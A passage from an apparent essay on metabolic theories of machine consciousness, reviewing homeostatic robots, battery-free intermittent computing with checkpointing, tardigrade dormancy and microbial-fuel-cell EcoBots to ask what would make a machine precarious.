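*Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) compares a low battery to hunger and asks how having a low battery differs from feeling bad about it. Representing the charge does not seem to be enough for feeling, since a battery gauge already does that. *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes Man and Damasio's complaint that robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it "in a mental space". Man and Damasio therefore seem to have a richer kind of representation in mind. But their theory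 needs to explain the mental space itself, so mentioning one doesn't tell engineers what to build.

In the same interview, Damasio says that a vulnerable robot could become conscious, though in a different way from us. He also stresses that present machines are far from having our kind of vulnerability. Someone can disconnect a robot or destroy it with an axe, but it doesn't grow, age and decline as a living body does.

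### Machines with simulated needs

Researchers have mostly tested these ideas with simulated needs. *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) describes a robot that had to keep its charge and temperature within limits while doing another task. It did the task without running low on charge. However, the researchers simulated both readings, because they might have lost data if a real battery had run out.

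In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023), agents learned to keep their batteries near a target level. Those with a slow or normal "metabolism" (the rate at which they used charge) generally stayed near it, but an agent with a fast metabolism usually remained below it. The agent with the slowest metabolism had plenty of time to explore but stayed close to the charging stations because that earned it the most reward. The researchers defined the reward, so this behaviour reflected their choice as well as the agent's needs.

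Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticise earlier homeostatic systems for keeping arbitrary numbers within a range when nothing that happened to those numbers affected how the system worked. They tried to avoid this with a network that classified handwritten digits. The digits acted on the network's learning rate, which sets how much it changes after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. After every 100 images, the network followed these steps:

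1. It classified a digit and predicted how that digit would change its learning rate.
2. It simulated itself learning from its 100 most recent images, once with the changed rate and once with the current one.
3. It accepted the change only if the changed rate gave better accuracy.

The experimenters also kept swapping the labels of randomly chosen digits, so images of 0 might suddenly count as 9. When labels never changed, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. When they changed after every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network continued to learn. A third network, whose learning rate changed at random, gave very erratic results, so a varying rate alone does not explain the self-regulating network's success.

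The experiment shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its own learning rate, but not that vulnerability caused the benefit. Man and colleagues did not compare their method with standard methods that adjust learning automatically. The vulnerability itself is also flawed. In their published outline of the program, an accepted digit changes the learning rate as the network predicted, even if the network misidentified the digit, so the mistake affects only which change the network considers. An animal that mistakes a poisonous mushroom for an edible one still suffers the effects of the poison.

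In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, try to define vulnerability more carefully than earlier work did. They call an agent vulnerable to the extent that its surroundings can impair its sensing, acting or decision-making in ways that threaten its survival. They call it mortal if it can enter a state from which it cannot recover, whereas most simulated agents restart after they fail. But they allow that outsiders might be able to restore a "dead" agent. A robot with a flat battery could therefore count as mortal even if none of its parts had decayed, so mortality in this sense is a weaker condition than precariousness.

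Christov-Moore and colleagues outline a way to study such agents but do not report building one. In *Energy Transduction and Material Logic for Autonomous Soft Robots*, Liu (2026) works with physical robots whose materials perform simple control functions that normally need electronics. Liu presents this as a preliminary framework for homeostatic machines.

### Whose stake it is

A critic can object that all these stakes belong to the designer. Man and colleagues decided that accuracy was good for their network, and could have driven it toward inaccuracy instead by changing one line of the program. Chandaria and colleagues similarly say that a system's self-preservation should follow from its organisation and not from a programmed goal. On this view, a robot that avoids a flat battery may serve its owner's interests and have none of its own.

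The usual reply is that organisms did not choose their limits either. Natural selection shaped the temperature a shrew maintains and the hunger it feels, yet we don't conclude that its hunger belongs to evolution. The critic can answer that a designer has interests and evolution does not, so only the machine's goals could belong to someone else.

Selective breeding is a problem for this answer. Farmers have bred chickens to eat a lot and grow quickly for the farmers' benefit. The hunger still belongs to the chickens, even though people partly designed their appetites. A system can therefore have a stake even when its designer has interests too.

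A better test is what happens when a system exceeds its limits. The programmer of a simulated robot can make a charge of zero harmless by declaring it so, whereas changing a chicken's appetite would not stop starvation from harming it. By this test, a laptop has more at stake in its temperature than the simulated robots have in their charge, because lifting the software limit would not stop heat from damaging the processor. But the laptop is at risk only from its own activity and would be safe if it never ran again, while the chicken has to keep its metabolism going to stay intact.

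## Devices that run on harvested energy without a battery

Some small computers have no battery. They collect energy from light, radio waves or movement, store it briefly in a capacitor, and shut down whenever the charge runs low, which can happen several times a second. Engineers call this intermittent computing. These devices are a harder test for metabolic views than a chip on mains power, because scarce energy affects what they do from moment to moment.

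### How the cycle works

1. A harvester, such as a solar cell or an antenna, charges the capacitor.
2. When the voltage reaches a set level, the processor starts.
3. The processor uses energy faster than the harvester supplies it, so the voltage falls.
4. Before the voltage gets too low, the software saves a checkpoint. This is a copy of its working state in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power.
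5. At a lower set level the processor stops, and everything in its ordinary working memory disappears.
6. The capacitor recharges, the processor restarts, and the software loads the checkpoint and carries on.

A capacitor with capacitance C delivers ½C(V₁² − V₂²) joules as its voltage falls from V₁ to V₂. A 100-microfarad capacitor falling from 3 volts to 2 delivers ½ × 0.0001 × (9 − 4) joules, or 250 microjoules. This could run a processor drawing 1 milliwatt for a quarter of a second. At 24 picojoules per synaptic event, roughly the figure for Intel's Loihi chips, it would cover about ten million events. But a 16-chip Loihi 2 system that processed audio of toy cars drew 16.2 watts, nearly all of it static power, and would use the 250 microjoules in about 15 microseconds.

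*Sensing, Computing, and Communications for Energy Harvesting IoTs* (Ma, Lan and colleagues, 2019) reports that a solar cell can produce 26.7 milliwatts per square centimetre in intense sunlight but only 16 microwatts in dim indoor light. A heat harvester on a person's wrist produces about 14 microwatts per square centimetre, and an antenna two feet from a Wi-Fi transmitter collects about 100 microwatts. At 100 microwatts, the capacitor in the example takes two and a half seconds to recharge from 2 volts to 3, so the 1-milliwatt processor can run for only a tenth of the time.

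### Getting a program through a power failure

In *Mementos*, Ransford, Sorber and Fu (2011) worked on tiny computers powered by radio waves from a nearby tag reader. Their prototype's capacitor held about 100 microjoules, eight orders of magnitude less than two AA batteries, and they expected a power failure roughly every 100 milliseconds. A program that needed longer than this would restart after each failure and never finish.

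Mementos adds voltage checks to a program and saves a checkpoint when the voltage drops below a threshold. In one example, the processor draws 238 microamps, needs 17.5 milliseconds to write a checkpoint, and cannot write below 2.2 volts. A steady current I lowers a capacitor's voltage by It/C in time t, so writing the checkpoint lowers the voltage of a 10-microfarad capacitor by about 0.42 volts. The processor must therefore start writing while the voltage is at least 2.62 volts.

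The checks themselves use energy. With unlimited power, a small encryption program took about 70,000 processor cycles without Mementos and 303,000 with a check on every pass through every loop. A timer that limited the checks reduced this to 79,000. When Ransford and colleagues simulated the program with voltages recorded from real hardware, it needed at least three to five power cycles to finish, even with perfectly timed checkpoints.

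Resuming can also corrupt a calculation. Suppose a program multiplies two long numbers digit by digit and keeps the carried digit in non-volatile memory. If the power fails just after the program updates the carry, the program may repeat that step with the new carry and get the wrong product. *Alpaca* (Maeng, Colin and Lucia, 2019) prevents this by having programmers divide a program into tasks. Each task works on private copies of any data at risk, and its changes become permanent only when it finishes. An interrupted task starts again as if it had never run. Alpaca was on average at least four times as fast as the earlier systems in the paper's comparison.

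An interrupted run is usually considered correct if it behaves like some possible run on continuous power. *Towards a Formal Foundation of Intermittent Computing* (Surbatovich, Jia and Lucia, 2020) shows that most existing systems can fail this standard when a program repeats a measurement. For example, a program might record "hot" if it reads more than 30 degrees and "normal" otherwise. If it reads 31, records "hot", loses power, and then reads 29 after restarting, its memory may contain both records, which cannot happen in an uninterrupted run.

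A power outage may delay a battery-free device's answer, but engineers treat any further effect of the energy supply on the computation as a fault. In a food-restricted mouse, by contrast, the change in neural coding is part of how the brain copes with scarcity.

### Adapting to the available energy

Other devices change how they work when energy is short. Coala, a system by Majid, Delle Donne and Maeng, runs several tasks together when it has enough energy and saves its progress partway through a task when it doesn't. This cut running time by up to 54% compared with an earlier system.

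Williams and Hicks (2024), in *Energy-adaptive Buffering for Efficient, Responsive, and Persistent Batteryless Systems*, vary the size of the energy store. They first simulated a solar-powered device carried by a pedestrian. With a 1-millifarad capacitor, the device started more than eight times sooner than with a 300-millifarad one, but ran for an average of 10 seconds at a time instead of 880. The large capacitor kept the device on for 49% of the time, compared with 27% for the small one, because it could store the energy from short bursts of strong light. But at night, the large capacitor never charged enough to start the device.

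The REACT circuit starts with a small capacitor and connects others when energy is plentiful. When the voltage falls, it reconnects capacitors end to end. Two capacitors at 1 volt each then supply 2 volts, so the processor can use charge that was stored at too low a voltage to run it. On average, REACT made 25.6% more energy available for useful work than fixed capacitors.

*Energy-Adaptive Checkpoint-Free Intermittent Inference for Low Power Energy Harvesting Systems* describes a neural network that can adapt in a similar way by switching to a low-power mode while it runs.

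*NExUME* (Mishra, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) also adapts training, by adjusting how many neurons the procedure switches off at random and how many bits it uses for each number. If a device learned this way while it ran, its energy supply could have a lasting effect, because a network trained through a dark winter might end up with different connections from one trained in summer. This would be closer to what happens in the mice than a checkpoint is, since energy would affect what the device learned as well as when it ran.

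### A handheld console without a battery

De Winkel, Kortbeek and colleagues (2020) showed in *Battery-Free Game Boy* that the same cycle can run a games console. Their console plays unmodified Nintendo games on energy from solar panels and from buttons that generate electricity when pressed. It has a 3.3-millifarad capacitor, starts at 4 volts, and saves only the parts of the game's memory that have changed. After a complete loss of power, the game can resume with a character in the middle of a jump.

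In bright light, the console ran *Tetris* for ten seconds or more at a time, with interruptions of less than a second. With half as much light, it ran for about 3.5 seconds and then stopped for more than a second. It needed 11.5 milliwatts, and the solar panels supplied about 10.1 in the brighter light. Each button press added at least 0.66 millijoules. At about two presses a second, which is typical for *Tetris*, the player added 1.3 milliwatts, almost all of the missing power.

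The player therefore supplies part of the power, and the software can influence how much. De Winkel and colleagues made players press a button repeatedly instead of holding it down, and suggested designing games that reward rapid pressing.

### Spiking networks on harvested energy

Neuromorphic computing suits these devices because it can use very little power. *EdgeSpike* (2026) proposes spiking networks for sensors that must run for years on small batteries or harvested energy. *Real-Time Neuromorphic Spectrum Intelligence Simulator* (2025) combines models of spiking networks with models of radio nodes that harvest energy from friction.

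Spiking networks need their own kind of checkpoint, and *Intermittent Neuromorphic Wearable Systems* (Qazi, Njor and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a network that recognises 12 hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles, with about 70% accuracy. The checkpoint records the current time step, the simulated neurons' voltages and currents, and the spikes needed to continue. It omits the connection weights because they stay fixed.

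Qazi and colleagues estimate that recognising one gesture takes 503 microjoules without checkpoints and 884 with well-placed ones. Saving after every layer would raise this to 3,479. The 100-microfarad capacitor in the earlier example could never finish the version without checkpoints in one charge, but it could finish the version with well-placed checkpoints over at least four charges. The researchers have not yet tested the design on neuromorphic hardware.

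Greater efficiency can let a device run without interruption on the same harvested power. A harvester that supplies 100 microwatts can run a 1-milliwatt processor only a tenth of the time, but it can run a 100-microwatt processor continuously. *Adaptive Spiking with Plasticity for Energy Aware Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) calculates that a 100-microwatt system could run for more than six months on a coin cell, and perhaps indefinitely with harvested energy. Engineers may use the saved power for more computation, which would bring the shortage back.

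### What these devices share with organisms

Battery-free devices store energy in Boden's sense. They also have energy-to-dynamics feedback, because when the voltage falls, the software saves its work and then the processor stops. Unlike an energy variable in a simulation, the stored energy is physical and powers the activity it regulates.

If this feedback is enough for consciousness, then a radio-powered tag that checks its memory for errors is conscious. Few people would accept that, so a metabolic view that requires only this feedback needs another condition to exclude the tag.

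Most of these devices lack self-provisioning, because nothing the processor computes brings more light to the solar cell. A plant also waits for light, but it provisions itself by growing the leaves that catch it. REACT comes slightly closer to self-provisioning, since its switching captures energy that a fixed capacitor would waste. A console whose games encouraged players to press more buttons would come closer still. It would get energy somewhat as a nestling gets food by begging, although the nestling also builds its body from the food.

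### Whether losing power is death

Erata, Goknil and colleagues (2022), in *ETAP*, write that a device "dies" when its stored energy falls too low, and Ransford and colleagues call the periods between failures "lifecycles". "Dies" is figurative here, since the console loses power about a dozen times a minute in the shade and restarts each time.

A power failure stops the device and clears its working memory. If the device has saved a good checkpoint, it can continue from there when power returns, although a saved sensor reading may be out of date. Without a checkpoint, it loses its progress but can still run the program from the beginning. An animal cannot resume after it dies. Giving glucose and oxygen to a shrew that died yesterday would not revive it, because its cells have broken down.

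### Organisms that pause

Some organisms can also pause. When its surroundings dry out, a tardigrade, an animal usually less than a millimetre long, can contract into a barrel shape and lose nearly all its water. Its metabolism becomes undetectable, but even after years it may start moving again within hours of getting wet. Many bacteria form spores that can survive far longer. If a console's ability to restart shows that it was never really at risk, the same seems true of a tardigrade.

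Maturana and Varela's theory implies that a tardigrade whose self-production stopped completely would be dead until someone added water, because autopoiesis cannot pause. Boden's view that metabolism can stop temporarily fits ordinary usage better, but a battery-free console in a drawer also keeps its potential to run, so the difference between them must lie in what each can resume.

A revived tardigrade resumes making and repairing its own parts, and its cells must repair the DNA damage that accumulated while it was dry. Bacterial spores also carry enzymes that repair their DNA when they germinate. A console that restarts loads its saved state but does not repair a worn button or an ageing capacitor. Saving checkpoints can add to the wear, because flash memory tolerates only a limited number of erasures. At one erasure a second, a block that could survive 100,000 erasures would last just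 over a day.

The tardigrade's survival also depends on special conditions. Drying stops its metabolism, but also stops most of the reactions that would destroy its cells. If it stopped metabolising while wet and warm, it would soon decompose. Dormant organisms therefore show that life is not always precarious, but an active tardigrade's life still is. Torpor is a weaker pause, in which an animal's metabolism slows but does not stop.

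Being able to stop and restart doesn't rule out consciousness, since even people can do it briefly. For some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to around 18 °C and stop the circulation. The brain's electrical activity ceases, but the patient can later wake with memories intact.

| System | How long it can usually stop and still restart | What happens when it restarts |
|---|---|---|
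| Battery-free console | Years | It loads its saved state |
| Dried tardigrade | Often years | Its cells resume metabolism and repair damage |
| Deeply cooled patient | Roughly half an hour | Cells resume metabolism as blood flow returns |
| Shrew at normal body temperature | Minutes | Its cells resume metabolism if the damage is not too great |

None of this is a counterexample to metabolic views, because a tardigrade may have no experiences while it is dry, and a cooled patient presumably has none while the brain is inactive. The more relevant comparison is between active periods, when a tardigrade continually rebuilds itself and a console does not.

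### Robots that digest food

Researchers in Bristol, where Grey Walter had built his tortoises, gave robots a stronger connection to metabolism. Their EcoBots ran on microbial fuel cells, which work as follows:

1. Bacteria in a chamber without oxygen break down food.
2. They release electrons, which pass to an electrode.
3. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they typically combine with oxygen and hydrogen ions to form water.
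4. The current charges capacitors, and the robot acts when they hold enough energy.

EcoBot-I, from the early 2000s, ran on sugar. EcoBot-II ran on dead flies and moved towards light in short bursts separated by long periods of charging. EcoBot-III, which followed in 2010, could also take in food and water and expel waste.

An EcoBot that collected its own food would be self-provisioning, and it would contain real metabolism. But the bacteria inside it use the food to maintain and copy themselves and supply the robot only with electrons, so none of the food becomes part of the robot's wheels, motors or circuits. A cow also relies on microbes to digest grass, but it builds muscle and bone from the products.

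The EcoBots still come closer to precariousness than a solar-powered device does. If the robot stopped feeding its bacteria, they would eventually die, and it would lose part of its power source, which recharging the capacitors would not restore. The dependence is mostly one-way, however, because the bacteria help power the pumps and motors but do not make or repair them. A person could also add new bacteria to the same robot, much like replacing a battery.

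### What would make a device precarious

Engineers could add a circuit that destroys the chip at low voltage, so that a power failure does permanent damage. This would not make the chip precarious, just as a museum's plan to burn a painting does not make the painting precarious.

DRAM, the main working memory in most computers, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so circuits rewrite every bit many times a second. A solar-powered robot with a finite energy store could learn to find light and keep what it learned only in DRAM. If it then failed to find light, its energy would run out, the rewriting would stop, and it would permanently lose what it had learned.

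The robot would lose only a trained pattern, though. Its solar cells, motors and memory circuits would remain, and someone could train it again. If the circuit that steered it towards light were made of wires like Gordon Pask's iron threads, which grew while current flowed and dissolved when it stopped, the robot's activity would build and preserve part of the hardware that made that activity possible. Other parts would still come from a factory, so the robot would be only partly self-producing.

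Whether either robot is a candidate for experience depends on which version of the metabolic view one holds. Someone who thinks experience requires only the risk of permanent loss could accept the robot with DRAM. Someone who thinks it requires self-production would reject that robot but might see the one with growing wires as progress toward that. Both would probably also require more than light-seeking, because otherwise they would have to accept bacteria too.

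The idea that permanent loss matters in itself has another problem. Two identical robots with DRAM could sense, learn and act in the same way until the power fails, even if one of them sent a copy of its memory to a distant computer every minute. If the risk of permanent loss made experience possible, the robot without a backup might feel something while the other felt nothing, only because of a file stored elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a person would stop feeling pain if someone made a perfect backup of their brain. A defender of a metabolic view can avoid this result by requiring a system to be maintaining and rebuilding itself now, whether or not someone could restore it later.
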